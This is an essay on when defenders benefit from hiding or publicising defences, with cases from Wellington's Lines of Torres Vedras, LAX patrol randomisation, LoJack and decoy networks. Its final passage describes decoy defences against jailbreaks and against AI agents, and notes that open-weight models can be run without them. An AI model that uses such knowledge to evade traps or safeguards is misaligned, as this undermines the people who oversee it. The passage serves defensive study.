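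The Lines had a weak stretch along the eight miles west of the hill above Sobral. It had only two small forts when Masséna arrived, because Wellington had not originally planned to hold that ground. Wellington filled the gap with more than 20,000 soldiers and started new works in view of the French. This stretch tempted Masséna more than any other, but Pelet thought the army had too few men to attack, and that even if it broke through it could not also seize and hold Lisbon. According to Dores Costa, the historian Donald Horward believes that the defeat at Bussaco put Masséna off attacking again. If so, the forts worked partly because of a battle that Wellington had fought in the open two weeks earlier.

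Wellington would have welcomed an assault. The chief of staff of the Portuguese army wrote on 15 October that there was little doubt that it would fail. After the fighting at Sobral, the British pulled their outposts back a few hundred yards, probably to tempt the French up the road. History of War suggests that the Lines were, in a sense, too strong, because they deterred Masséna from the attack that would have ruined him.

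That left hunger to defeat Masséna. Wellington had expected the French to leave within days, but they stayed much longer because peasants had hidden food they were supposed to destroy, and French soldiers were good at finding it. Oman concludes that the forts, the devastation and the irregulars behind the French army each depended on the other two. If the countryside had been full of food, Masséna could have camped in front of the forts until reinforcements came.

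The Lines would probably have stopped the army Masséna brought even if he had known about them, since Wellington had more regular soldiers and could move them behind the hills. Because the Lines were secret, the French arrived in poor condition. Secrecy would have gained Wellington very little if the forts had been weak, since Masséna saw for himself what they were only three days after his cavalry found them.

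### What Masséna might have done with a map

We can only infer what the French would have done if they had understood the Lines in advance, but there is some evidence, because Masséna's generals argued over several of the choices at the time.

Napoleon would probably have sent the army into Portugal even if he had known about the Lines. When General Foy, whom Masséna had sent to Paris, described them to him on 22 November, he agreed that nobody could expect to storm them but wanted the army to stay in Portugal and wear the British down. He might still have cancelled the invasion had he known earlier, since that is easier than calling back an army already there.

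With a map of the Lines, Masséna would more likely have stopped at Coimbra. Ney and Junot had already recommended this, and the map would have greatly strengthened their case. Napoleon later asked why Masséna had not stayed there, but when Foy replied that Napoleon would then have blamed Masséna for not marching on, Napoleon smiled and admitted it. The map would have had to be a good one, because the news on 5 October that some kind of lines existed only encouraged Masséna.

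Bringing siege guns would have been slow. The French had heavy artillery, which they had used to breach the walls of Ciudad Rodrigo that summer. But Masséna was short of draught animals by the time he reached Coimbra, and once the autumn rain began no cannon could leave the paved roads. A siege would have needed a secure base, a guarded road to Spain and probably a start in the following spring. It would also have needed more men, because Masséna's army was outnumbered and guns alone would not have made up for that.

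Masséna's army alone would not have benefited from taking another route. British gunboats controlled the Tagus estuary, so he had to approach Lisbon from the north. Oman thinks a second large army on the southern bank could have rescued the campaign. Only Marshal Soult, who commanded in southern Spain, had enough men to form one, and providing them would have meant giving up most of his conquests. Napoleon never ordered him to do so and would not put one general in charge of both armies.

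Williams suggests that the French might have raced to cut Wellington off before he reached safety. The two days they spent plundering Coimbra gave the allied infantry a lead that it never lost. A general who knew about the Lines might have kept his men moving, though it is far from certain that he would have won.

The best French option might have been to attack earlier. Napoleon instructed Masséna to spend the summer of 1810 on the frontier fortresses and not to enter Lisbon yet, because the French could not feed the city. That delay made sense if Lisbon would be no harder to take in October than in May, but the outer line was growing stronger every month. Secrecy was probably worth more to Wellington while his engineers were still digging than after they had finished, because an enemy who knows a defence is half-built has reason to attack before it is complete.

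On balance, a well-informed Masséna would probably have come sooner, or later and better prepared. Wellington was better off with the campaign he got.

### The case for showing strength

A hidden defence cannot deter an invasion, and even a failed invasion can do terrible harm. History of War says that about 300,000 people left their homes for the shelter of the Lines, and that some 40,000 are said to have died around Lisbon that winter. Dores Costa cites a count by parish priests of 2,969 murders in the bishopric of Coimbra, which had about 285,000 people. Disease may have killed more than 35,000 there, about one person in eight.

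The secrecy may also have made people trust Wellington less. In September 1810 a rumour spread in Lisbon that the British meant to sail away without fighting, and militiamen rioted and proposed to seize forts with British garrisons. The main cause was careless talk by Sousa and his friends. But people who had no idea how strong the Lines were had little reason to disbelieve the rumour, and some of them may have been slower to abandon their homes and burn their food.

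*Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), by the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, examines this choice for secret military capabilities in peacetime. A state that reveals a capability may deter a rival or strengthen its own bargaining position, but it also gives the rival time to prepare a response, so the capability may be worth less if war comes. Green and Long argue that the decision depends largely on how well the rival could counter the capability once it was known, and on whether the state has other means of doing the same job. A state can risk revealing a capability that the rival can do little about or that the state could replace. It should be most reluctant to reveal its only means of doing something important when the rival could easily counter it.

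Wellington had no substitute for the Lines, and if they failed he would have to evacuate his army by sea. They became harder for the French to counter as the work went on. In the winter of 1809 the French needed only to march before Fletcher had finished, so Green and Long's reasoning supports keeping the Lines secret at that stage. By September 1810 the French would have needed siege guns, many more men and several months. Wellington then had much less to lose by revealing the Lines, and Masséna had not yet left the frontier, so this was the best time to announce them, if there was a good time at all.

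There were still reasons to keep the Lines secret. Green and Long were writing about rivals at peace, who may change their plans when they learn something alarming, but Napoleon had already sent an army to conquer Portugal. A warning might only have kept 65,000 healthy Frenchmen near their supplies until they were ready.

Wellington would also have had trouble making a warning believable without giving too much away. Masséna was not impressed when he heard that the Lines existed, and gave up on attacking only when he saw them. To convince him from a distance, Wellington might have had to reveal how many forts there were and where they stood, and an accurate plan would have shown the gap at Sobral. A vaguer announcement that Lisbon had strong defences would have been safe enough and might have calmed the city, but Masséna would probably have taken it for a bluff.

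Whether to hide or publish a defence also depends on whose losses count. Wellington needed to keep a British army in the peninsula and wear down the French, so it suited him to have Masséna's army starving outside Lisbon. The Portuguese, whose farms and towns lay along the French route, had more reason to want the forts publicised in the hope that the French would stay in Spain.

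## Airport patrols: published odds and secret rosters

An attacker can study an airport's checkpoints by driving past them every morning for months, whereas Masséna first saw the Lines of Torres Vedras after he had marched an army up to them. Until 2007, the police at Los Angeles International Airport ran one vehicle checkpoint a day on the roads leading in. They left it in place all day and moved it from road to road in a fixed order that eventually repeated. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) point out in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* that an attacker could have predicted which road the police would search on a given date.

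Los Angeles Airport handled more than 60 million passengers a year, and the police did not have enough officers to search everywhere. Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport* is an interview with Milind Tambe, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California. According to Tambe, the police worried most about a bomb in a vehicle, and about attackers who would watch the airport beforehand to find holes in its security. The police wanted to be unpredictable, but people are bad at inventing random schedules, so Tambe's group wrote a program, ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes), to generate them. It began scheduling checkpoints in August 2007 and patrols with bomb-sniffing dogs that November.

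### How ARMOR chooses

*Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) explains how the ARMOR program works. The police first estimate how much harm an attack by each road would do and how likely a checkpoint there is to catch the attacker. Heavy traffic lowers that chance. They also estimate what different kinds of attacker, such as a well-financed terrorist or an amateur, would gain from success or lose from capture. ARMOR calculates the best odds for using each combination of checkpoints, then draws the roster at random according to those odds.

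Suppose there are three roads and enough officers for two checkpoints. If roads A and B lead to valuable targets and road C does not, ARMOR might pick A and B 70 per cent of the time, A and C 15 per cent, and B and C 15 per cent. Road C still gets a checkpoint on three days in ten, so an attacker can't be sure it will be open. Officers can overrule the random choice if they have a tip about a road, but the program warns them if they make a choice it would almost never have made, because frequent changes would distort the odds.

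The airport was open about the system. In October 2007, during the trial run, the Los Angeles Times' *Software enlisted in airport security* named the student whose doctoral thesis it was based on, and television stations covered it too. The researchers published the full method but withheld some numbers supplied by the police, including how many kinds of attacker the program considered. The police kept each day's roster secret. The roster works much like a cipher key, since a leaked one is out of date by the next draw. The police did not publish the odds, but ARMOR's calculation assumes that an attacker will learn them by watching. Taylor and colleagues therefore argue that knowing about the system does not weaken it, and that publicity may even deter attackers.

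### The evidence that it worked

Much of the evidence for ARMOR comes from its own model. Pita and colleagues calculated that three dog teams following ARMOR's weighted odds protected the airport's eight terminals better than six teams sent to terminals with equal odds. This result depends on values the police supplied, and ARMOR was bound to do well on a measure it was built to maximise. The police had also not used equal odds before, so the calculation does not compare ARMOR with their earlier practice.

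The researchers then tested the method on volunteers, who played a game in which they chose where to steal gold guarded by pirates and earned money according to how well they did. Some knew the guards' exact odds, while others knew nothing about them. Taylor and colleagues report that ARMOR's odds did better than equal odds under every condition they tried. The experiment is useful because people do not always choose the attack that is best in theory, though paid volunteers may not behave like terrorists.

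Officers at ARMOR's checkpoints found firearms in seven stops in January 2009 and made five arrests. One car held 22 guns. Taylor and colleagues call these results encouraging but not conclusive, which is still too generous. Nobody knows how many guns got past the checkpoints, and a driver with a gun may not be planning an attack. The police had also received more money and were running several checkpoints a day instead of one, so they would probably have found more guns however they chose the checkpoint locations.

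Police chiefs and outside security experts praised ARMOR. But Taylor and colleagues, who helped to develop it, acknowledge that nobody had measured whether it deterred attacks, which would require knowing how many attacks it had prevented. Switching ARMOR on and off on different days would be a fairer test, but they thought this impractical and possibly unethical. The police also treated arrest statistics as sensitive and did not give them to researchers.

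The best reason to prefer ARMOR to the old method is that the old sequence repeated, so anybody could have learned it. Other agencies were persuaded to adopt similar systems. *Stackelberg Security Games*, by Sinha, Fang and colleagues, lists one for US air marshals from 2009 and others for Coast Guard patrols in Boston, New York and other ports.

### A Stackelberg security game

These systems all use Stackelberg games, named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees it before responding. In the security version, the leader is a defender with more targets than guards, who commits to odds for guarding each target. The attacker learns the odds, but not where the guards are on the day, and attacks whichever target gives him the best result on average.

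Each target *t* has two values for the defender: *U*ᶜ(*t*) if an attack comes while a guard is covering it and *U*ᵘ(*t*) if no guard is there. If a guard covers it with probability *c*, an attack on it is worth on average

*c* · *U*ᶜ(*t*) + (1 − *c*) · *U*ᵘ(*t*)

to the defender. The attacker has two values of his own for each target, and a similar formula gives his average. The solution is the set of odds that leaves the defender best off once the attacker has made his best reply. When two targets suit the attacker equally well, the usual convention is that he picks the one the defender prefers, because a tiny change in the odds would persuade him to.

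### One guard and two targets

Suppose a single guard can protect either target A or target B. The defender loses 10 if an attack on A succeeds and 4 if an attack on B succeeds. A guarded target is safe. If the guard always stands at A and the attacker knows it, the attacker chooses B and the defender loses 4 each time.

Now let the guard choose A with probability *p*. On average an attack on A costs 10(1 − *p*), and an attack on B costs 4*p*. Guarding A more often makes B more dangerous, so the defender does best when the two costs are equal:

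10(1 − *p*) = 4*p*, which gives *p* = 5/7.

Either attack then causes an average loss of 20/7, or about 2.86. Tossing a coin would be worse, because an attacker who knew that the guard split his time equally would attack A, causing an average loss of 5. An attacker who watched the guard for 80 days could usually estimate the odds of 5/7 to within ten percentage points, but this would not help him, because both targets are equally attractive at those odds.

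An attacker who knew each day's roster would strike B on the five days in seven when the guard was at A, and A on the other two, so the average loss would be (5/7 × 4) + (2/7 × 10) = 40/7, or about 5.71. That is twice the loss with a secret roster, and more than the loss of 4 from always keeping the guard at A. If the attacker sees the roster on more than 40 per cent of the days when he attacks, the defender should give up random patrols and leave the guard at A.

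The defender could instead post a hidden guard permanently at A. Suppose the attacker suspects nothing and strikes A first because it is worth more. He fails, learns about the guard, and attacks B from then on, so the defender's losses are 0, 4, 4 and so on. The table shows the totals.

| Attacks so far | Random guard, odds known | Fixed guard at A, hidden until the first attack | Fixed guard at A, known from the start |
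|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.86 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 5.71 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 8.57 | 8 | 12 |
| 4 | 11.43 | 12 | 16 |

The hidden guard works better than random patrols for up to three attacks and worse from the fourth onward. This quantifies Swire's point that surprise loses its value as attacks are repeated. Wellington needed to surprise Masséna only once, whereas a police force has to expect many attempts.

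These figures assume that each attacker picks one target and always attacks it, that his gain equals the defender's loss, and that the guard's choice on one day gives no clue about the next day's. They also assume that the attacker who fails at A survives or tells the others what happened.

The hidden guard depends most on the assumption that the attacker suspects nothing. An adversary who plans ahead may well guess that the defender has protected the more valuable target. Suppose that he falls for the trick with probability *s* and otherwise goes straight to B. The defender's expected loss over *n* attacks is then 4(*n* − *s*), which is lower than with random patrols only if *s* is more than 2*n*/7. To do better than random patrols, the defender must be at least 29 per cent sure of fooling him if there is one attack, and 86 per cent sure if there are three.

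A defender who could change plans would hide a guard at A for the first attack and switch to random patrols afterwards. He would lose nothing in the first attack and 2.86 in each later one, which is better than either plan alone. This works only if the attacker reveals what he knows by attacking.

### Why publishing the odds can cost nothing

The two-target example is a zero-sum game, where one side gains exactly what the other loses. In such a game, the defender chooses the odds that minimise the damage from the attacker's best attack. The defender already assumes that the attacker knows these odds, so publishing them cannot raise the loss above what the defender planned for.

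Keeping the odds secret might still help against a careless attacker. If there were a third target worth only 1, which the guard never visited, an attacker who didn't know the odds might waste an attack on it. But an attacker who knows what the targets are worth can calculate the odds himself, so a defender should not count on this mistake.

In a zero-sum game, publishing more than the odds does not help the defender. Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues (2015) argue in *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security* that the attacker can always ignore hints about the day's roster and do as well as before. The hints therefore cannot hurt him, and the defender gains only when the attacker loses.

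Real security games are usually not zero-sum. Pita and colleagues note that a terrorist may gain from the publicity even if the police catch him. In such games, a defender can sometimes do better by committing openly than by choosing when the attacker does. But some attackers won't spend months watching before they strike, and if the best defence against them were different from the best defence against those who do, the police would have to guess which kind of attacker they faced.

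Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, worked out when the police need not guess. They compared the best defence against an attacker who sees the odds with the best defence when both sides choose simultaneously. In the simultaneous game they looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side would gain by changing alone. They proved that every best committed defence is also an equilibrium defence if two conditions hold:

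- The attacker strikes only one target.
- A guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group.

A guard must always help the defender and hurt the attacker, but the game need not be zero-sum. The proof replaces the defender's values with the opposite of the attacker's and shows that the defender's equilibrium odds stay the same. Los Angeles airport meets the second condition because each checkpoint or dog team covers one place at a time. With interchangeable guards like these, the defender normally has only one best set of odds, which is the same whether or not anyone is watching.

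Air marshals do not meet the second condition, because a marshal who flies out has to fly back. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, a marshal can take either flights 1 and 2 or flights 3 and 4, and the attacker has no interest in 3 and 4. The defender would much prefer an attack on flight 1 to one on flight 2. If the attacker can't see the odds, the marshal should always take flights 1 and 2, but then the attacker picks flight 2 and the defender scores −2. If the defender openly commits to sending the marshal on flights 3 and 4 half the time, flight 1 becomes attractive enough that the attacker chooses it, and the defender scores 9.5. Guarding flights 3 and 4 helps only because the attacker knows about it. Such cases seem to be rare. In thousands of games that Korzhyk and colleagues generated at random, the two defences differed in fewer than 6 per cent of those with a single attack,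 whatever settings they used.

The best published defence and the best hidden one differ much more often when the attacker can strike several targets at once. Suppose there is one guard, and the attacker will hit two of three targets. The defender loses 11 if the first target is hit without the guard there and 10 if it is hit with him there. For each of the other two, the loss is 3 without the guard and zero with him. If the attacker can't see the odds, the guard should ignore the first target, because his presence there would reduce the loss by only 1. The attacker then always hits it, and the expected total loss is 12.5. If the attacker can see the odds, the guard should spend two-thirds of his time at the first target, which is just enough to send both attacks elsewhere, and the expected total loss falls to 5. Hiding this defence would lose most of its benefit, because the guard protects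 the first target mainly by deterring attacks, and the attacker has to know the odds to be deterred.

Openness may not help a weak defender in the same way. In *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games*, Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2021) studied two sides that divide limited forces among several sites. The side with the larger force at a site wins it. One side may first openly place some forces that it cannot move later. The stronger side can gain by putting more at one site than its opponent has in total, so that the opponent gives that site up. The weaker side never gains from placing forces openly if both sides value the sites in the same way, though it sometimes can if they value them differently.

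### When hiding something pays

The case for publishing the odds assumes that the attacker already knows how many guards there are and what each target is worth. Secrecy can help when the defender has information like this that the attacker lacks.

In *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, Guo, An and colleagues consider a police station that has one patrol on half of all days and two on the rest. The police lose 12 from a successful attack on district A or B, and 2 from one on district C. With one patrol, they divide their time equally between A and B and expect to lose 6. With two visible patrols, they must also spend some time in C, or the attacker will go there, and they expect to lose 1.5.

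If the second patrol wears plain clothes, the attacker sees one patrol every day. He knows there may be a second but can't tell when. Attacking A or B is still his best choice, since it gains him 3 on average, compared with 2 for C. The police can therefore ignore C, and on days with two patrols they cover both A and B and lose nothing. Over all days, hiding the second patrol cuts the expected loss from 3.75 to 3.

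This is consistent with the rule about publishing odds. The police could announce that on average they cover A and B three-quarters of the time and never cover C, and their expected loss would still be 3. They have to hide which days have two patrols, but that is part of the roster. They don't have to deceive anyone about the existence of plainclothes officers, because the attacker in this model knows about them and reasons correctly.

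Guo and colleagues prove that in a zero-sum game of this kind, a defender who can hide patrols does at least as well as one who commits openly. The advantage can disappear when the game isn't zero-sum. For example, if the police gained 8 by catching somebody in C, they would do better to show both patrols and drive the attacker there. The result also depends on the attacker being unable to spot the disguised patrol. The police can't fake extra officers in this game, only hide the ones they have.

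A defender may also want to hide which targets are weak. The political scientist Robert Powell published a model of this in 2007. As Rabinovich and colleagues summarise it, hiding a target's vulnerability can matter more than defending the target. Extra guards can reveal the weak point to an attacker. For example, suppose two identical-looking buildings are each worth 10, and an attack succeeds 80 per cent of the time against one and 20 per cent against the other. Extra guards would cut the 80 per cent to 60. If the attacker sees them and understands why they are there, he attacks that building and the expected loss is 6. If the defender adds no guards, the attacker has to pick a building at random and the expected loss is 5. If the defender adds guards but hides them, the attacker still has to pick at random and the expected loss is 4.

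Powell's argument holds only if the attacker can see the guards but does not already know which target is weak, and if the guards can't make the weak target as safe as the strong one. If the guards in this example cut an attack's chance of success to 20 per cent, the defender could post them openly and lose only 2.

*Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem that unfolds over time, called the Deceptive Resource Allocation Game. Several sites might hold the asset that the attacker wants, and only the defender knows which one does. At each step, the attacker moves along a network of routes towards the sites while the defender sends resources to one of them. The attacker sees every shipment and wants to reach the asset before the defender has built up much protection there.

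A shipment to the real site strengthens it but helps the attacker identify it, while a shipment to a decoy misleads the attacker but leaves the real site weaker. Suppose there are two sites, equally likely to be the real one, and the defender sends the first shipment to the real site 70 per cent of the time. An attacker who knows this will be 70 per cent sure that the first site to receive a shipment is the real one. If the defender instead picks each site half the time, the attacker learns nothing from the first shipment, but half of these shipments go to the decoy. The defender has to weigh how much a decoy shipment delays the attacker against how much protection the real site loses.

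Pan and colleagues found an efficient way to calculate the best mixture, in which the defender uses decoys only when they improve the result. Deception depends on the attacker not knowing which asset is real and having to infer it from the shipments. If a spy identified the real asset for him, decoys would only waste the defender's resources. The game is zero-sum, so deception does not require the two sides to have any common interest.

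The risk researchers Jun Zhuang and Vicki Bier studied false announcements in a 2011 model. As Guo and colleagues describe it, the attacker hears what the defender claims to have done but can't see the real defence and doesn't know what type of defender he faces, so a false claim may mislead him. The model would give a different answer if he could check the claim before attacking. Zhuang and Bier did not conclude that defenders should generally deceive, and Rabinovich and colleagues cite their review of the subject for the point that disclosing defences is beneficial in many cases.

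Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues, in *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games*, showed that a defender can gain from false announcements even when the attacker knows exactly how often they are made. In their example, which also uses air marshals, 9 marshals protect 20 equally important flights. An attacker gains 1 if his flight has no marshal and loses 1 if it has one, while the defender loses 2 in the first case and gains 1 in the second. The attacker would gain 0.1 on average by attacking, so he attacks, and the defender loses 0.65 on average.

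Suppose the captain announces that there is a marshal on board on all 9 guarded flights and on 9 of the 11 unguarded ones, chosen at random. An attacker who hears the announcement knows that the chance of a marshal is exactly one-half. His expected gain from attacking is then zero, so he may as well give up, and slightly fewer false announcements would make giving up his better choice. On the other two flights the captain stays silent, so the attacker knows that there is no marshal and attacks. Since he picks one of those flights only one time in ten, the defender's expected loss falls from 0.65 to 0.2. The defender can't use the announcement on all 20 flights, because the attacker would then learn nothing from it and would attack as before.

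The scheme works only if the defender always keeps to the stated frequencies, because an attacker who suspects extra bluffing will ignore the announcements. The attacker must also be unable to spot the marshal and be willing to call off the attack after boarding. Finally, the game must not be zero-sum. In this example the attacker's average gain is 0.1 with or without announcements, and the defender benefits because a successful attack hurts the defender twice as much as it helps the attacker. If the defender lost only 1 from a successful attack, the expected loss would be 0.1 either way.

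Whether hints about the day's roster help the defender also depends on when the attacker hears them. In Xu and colleagues' example, he hears the announcement after choosing his flight. Rabinovich and colleagues studied an attacker who hears everything before choosing a target, and found that such hints then gain the defender nothing unless she also has other private information. In their example, a wildlife park ranger knows from radio tags which pastures the rhinos are using that day. By choosing what to say in public, she can make a poacher think the rhinos are probably grazing where she is on guard, without telling him where that is.

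## Car trackers and decoy computers: telling attackers that hidden defences exist

The game models of air marshals and plainclothes patrols assume that an attacker reasons correctly about defences he can't see. Car thieves provide some evidence of what real criminals do. LoJack is a radio transmitter hidden inside a car so that the police can find the car if it's stolen. Anyone can buy LoJack, so thieves can know it exists, but nothing on the outside of a car shows whether it has one. The owner of a computer network can similarly announce that some of its machines are decoys without saying which.

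### LoJack in American cities

The LoJack transmitter stays silent until the owner reports a theft. The police then switch it on remotely and follow its signal with specially equipped cars and helicopters. The transmitter can be hidden in many places in the car, so a thief in a hurry is unlikely to find it. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, reports that the police recovered 95 per cent of stolen cars with LoJack, compared with about 60 per cent of stolen cars overall. The average loss from a theft was about $1,000 with LoJack and $4,000 without it.

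In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998), the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt used figures for 1981 to 1994 from 57 American cities with more than 250,000 people. LoJack went on sale in Massachusetts in 1986, reached south Florida two years later, and served 12 markets by the end of 1994. Because it reached different places at different times, Ayres and Levitt could compare changes in car theft in cities with and without it. They also collected data on each city's economy, police and age distribution, which affect crime too.

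They estimated that every three LoJacks in a central city prevented about one car theft a year. Thefts fell less in the rest of the state. After LoJack arrived, the theft rate fell by 50 per cent in Boston, 35 per cent in Newark and almost 20 per cent in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Other things may have contributed to these falls. But rates of other crimes hardly changed, which makes it less likely that a general fall in crime explains the result, or that the thieves turned to burglary instead.

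LoJack owners received less than 10 per cent of the total benefit. Because the transmitter is hidden, a car that has one is no less likely to be stolen than the car beside it, so the owner gains only a better chance of getting the car back in good condition. If he has theft insurance, most of that gain goes to the insurer. Everyone else who parks in the city benefits from fewer thefts without paying. Ayres and Levitt calculated that in high-crime areas an extra LoJack was worth up to 15 times its cost to society, and concluded that people buy far too few of them. The discounts that some insurers offered were much too small to correct this.

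A small number of transmitters can have a large effect because professionals steal many cars. Suppose that 2 per cent of cars have LoJack, roughly the share that Ayres and Levitt studied, and that a chop shop (a workshop that dismantles stolen cars for their parts) takes in *n* cars a year at random. The chance that at least one of them has a transmitter is

1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is 64 per cent for 50 cars and 87 per cent for 100. One transmitter can lead the police to the whole workshop, and NBER reports that LoJack led to the break-up of 53 chop shops in Los Angeles alone. In Swire's model, repeated attacks usually wear out a secret, but here repetition hurts the thief, because finding a transmitter in one car tells him nothing about the next.

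Ayres (2007), in *freakonomics of car theft*, attributed the result to fear among professional thieves. Some of it must have come from arrests, which were three times as common for thefts of cars with LoJack, since thieves in prison can't steal cars. Those arrests would have reduced theft even if LoJack had been kept secret, but fear of the device could deter only thieves who knew it existed.

### A published list of protected cars in Mexico

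In Mexico, thieves could find out which cars had LoJack. The company that brought it to the country agreed to supply only Ford, which fitted it free to all new cars of certain models in four states. Ford started with one model in Jalisco in 2001 and had expanded to nine models by 2003. The four states contain Mexico City and Guadalajara, the country's two largest urban areas. Ford dealers ran publicity campaigns about the models that had LoJack, so thieves knew which models to avoid. The transmitter's position inside the car remained secret, so the police could still track a stolen car.

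Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, set out why this should matter. In his model, a thief steals a car if

*B*(1 − *P*) − *J* · *P* ≥ *C*,

where *B* is what the chop shop pays him, *P* is the chance that he fails, *J* is what going to jail costs him, and *C* is the time and equipment needed for the theft. Suppose that *B* is $1,000, *J* is $20,000 and *C* is $500, and that he fails one time in a hundred with an ordinary car and nine times in ten with a LoJack car. An ordinary car is then worth $790 to him before he subtracts his costs, so he steals it.

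If 2 per cent of cars have a hidden LoJack transmitter and the thief can't tell which, his chance of failure with any car rises to 2.8 per cent. The theft is now worth about $416, which is less than it costs him, so he leaves every car alone. If the protected cars are on a published list, he avoids those and steals the others as before. A thief with lower costs would keep stealing in either case, so hidden transmitters are unlikely to end car theft.

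Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, tested this with insurance companies' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004. He compared thefts before and after LoJack arrived, allowing for each state's trend and thieves' preference for some models. Insurers kept a theft on record even if the police recovered the car, so a fall in recorded thefts means that thieves stole fewer cars, not that the police recovered more.

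| Cars | Thefts a year before LoJack | Estimated change in thefts a year |
|---|---|---|
| LoJack models in LoJack states | 247 | −119 (48 per cent) |
| Same models in other states | 42 | +22 (52 per cent) |
| Other models in LoJack states | 3,873 | −298 (8 per cent), too uncertain to distinguish from no change |
| Other models in other states | 824 | +42 (5 per cent), too uncertain to distinguish from no change |

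Thefts of the protected cars fell by almost half, but additional thefts of the same models in states without LoJack offset about 18 per cent of the reduction. The theft risk for these models rose by 156 per cent in states without LoJack whose capitals were within 320 kilometres of a LoJack state's capital. Gonzalez-Navarro attributes this to chop shops that wanted parts for particular models and started to get them from elsewhere.

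He found no clear evidence that thieves switched to other models, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule it out. The estimate of −298 for other models in the LoJack states has a standard error of 236, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 760 to a rise of about 165. A rise of that size would more than cancel the 119 thefts prevented. His estimates had also changed a good deal since the 2008 draft, which used more Ford models, a longer period and a different statistical method. That draft put the fall in thefts at 55 per cent and concluded that thieves had made up for most of it by stealing other cars in neighbouring states.

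### What hiding the transmitters achieved

When LoJack arrived in American cities, unprotected cars became safer, but in Mexico unprotected cars of the listed models became more likely to be stolen. The transmitter was hidden inside the car in both countries, so the obvious explanation is that American thieves, unlike Mexican thieves, did not know which cars to avoid. Hiding that information seems to have spread the protection among all car owners, while publishing it gave most of the benefit to owners with the device and passed some of the risk to those without it.

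The comparison has weaknesses. Every new car of a listed model in the Mexican programme had a transmitter, while about one in fifty American cars had one. Mexican thieves used guns to take more than half of the vehicles they stole, and an armed robber may choose his target differently from someone who breaks into parked cars. LoJack's Mexican operator kept control of much of the tracking because it didn't trust the police to do it well. The Mexican records cover insured cars that were only a few years old, while the American study covers car theft across whole cities.

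In the Mexican programme, Ford paid for the first year of the tracking service. Owners then had to pay about $100 a year to keep it, and only 60 per cent did, but thieves could not see who had renewed. Gonzalez-Navarro estimated that the theft risk was 51 per cent lower in a car's first year and 44 per cent lower in its second, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that a defender needs to protect only some of the cars if thieves can't tell which, as the American results also imply. But thieves may not have known that the service could lapse.

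A better test would have been to publicise which models were protected in some Mexican states and keep this secret in others. A similar contrast arose over time, when Ford cancelled the programme in 2006 and LoJack became available to any car owner in Mexico. Gonzalez-Navarro expected this to reduce thefts of all cars, as in the United States, but his data end in 2004.

Ford had started the programme to sell more cars, and cancelled it when the company was under heavy pressure to cut costs. Buyers in the four states paid nothing extra and halved their risk of theft, yet Gonzalez-Navarro found that the models' market share did not rise. Hidden protection is even harder to sell, because it does less for the buyer. An owner would prefer thieves to know that his car is protected, as long as they can't find the transmitter, but his neighbours would prefer them not to know. A city that wanted the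 American result might therefore have to pay for some of the transmitters.

### Warning professional hackers about decoys

A decoy computer looks like part of a real network but holds nothing of value. An intruder who attacks it wastes time and may reveal himself, because nobody else has a reason to use it. Game theorists have modelled such defences for years, and *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) reviews 24 of these models. But a model can't show how skilled people behave when they suspect a trap.

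*The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) described an experiment designed to find out. Researchers from the US Department of Defense, Sandia National Laboratories and Texas Tech University recruited more than 130 professional red teamers, who break into networks for a living so that the owners can fix the weaknesses. Each spent two days attacking a test network. They were told to imagine that they belonged to a hostile group that already had a foothold in a company's network, and to learn as much as possible about valuable machines and how to break into them, without spoiling the group's chances of coming back later.

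The researchers varied whether the network contained decoys and whether they warned participants that deception might be in use. One group had both decoys and the warning, one had only decoys, one had only the warning, and the control group had neither.

The researchers recorded what the participants did on the network and asked them about it. Participants also completed personality questionnaires and tests of reasoning and memory, and the researchers measured their heart rate and the electrical conductance of their skin, which rises with stress. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues (*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, 2021) then compared the four conditions on several measures of how far the attackers got.

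Compared with the control group, the professional attackers changed their behaviour most when they faced decoys and had been warned about them. The warning did not reveal which machines were fake, so the attackers had reason to distrust real machines as well. A defender who uses decoys may therefore do better to say so, provided that he keeps their location secret.

A false warning that decoys were present had less effect than a true one. It is still attractive because it costs almost nothing, and an attacker who believes it may spend hours checking real machines or blame an ordinary fault on a trap. The effect would probably wear off with use, because an intruder who keeps finding real machines will stop believing the warning, a problem that a defender with a few real decoys does not have.

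The instructions probably made the warning more effective. Participants who were supposed to stay unnoticed had a good reason to avoid anything suspicious, whereas a criminal who plans to encrypt a company's files and demand a ransom that same night may not care about being noticed. The experiment also lasted only two days, so it tested attackers who knew there might be decoys, but not attackers who could return month after month and map them. The red teamers were professionals, but none of them risked going to jail.

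### Decoy answers inside an AI model

Recent work uses decoys against attacks on AI models and attacks carried out by them. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) cites HoneyTrap, which tries to trap people it catches attempting a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules), and AgentSnare, which builds decoy environments for AI agents. Russinovich, who works at Microsoft Azure, objects that neither can protect an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) for anyone to download. Both defences sit outside the model, so someone with the weights can run it without them.

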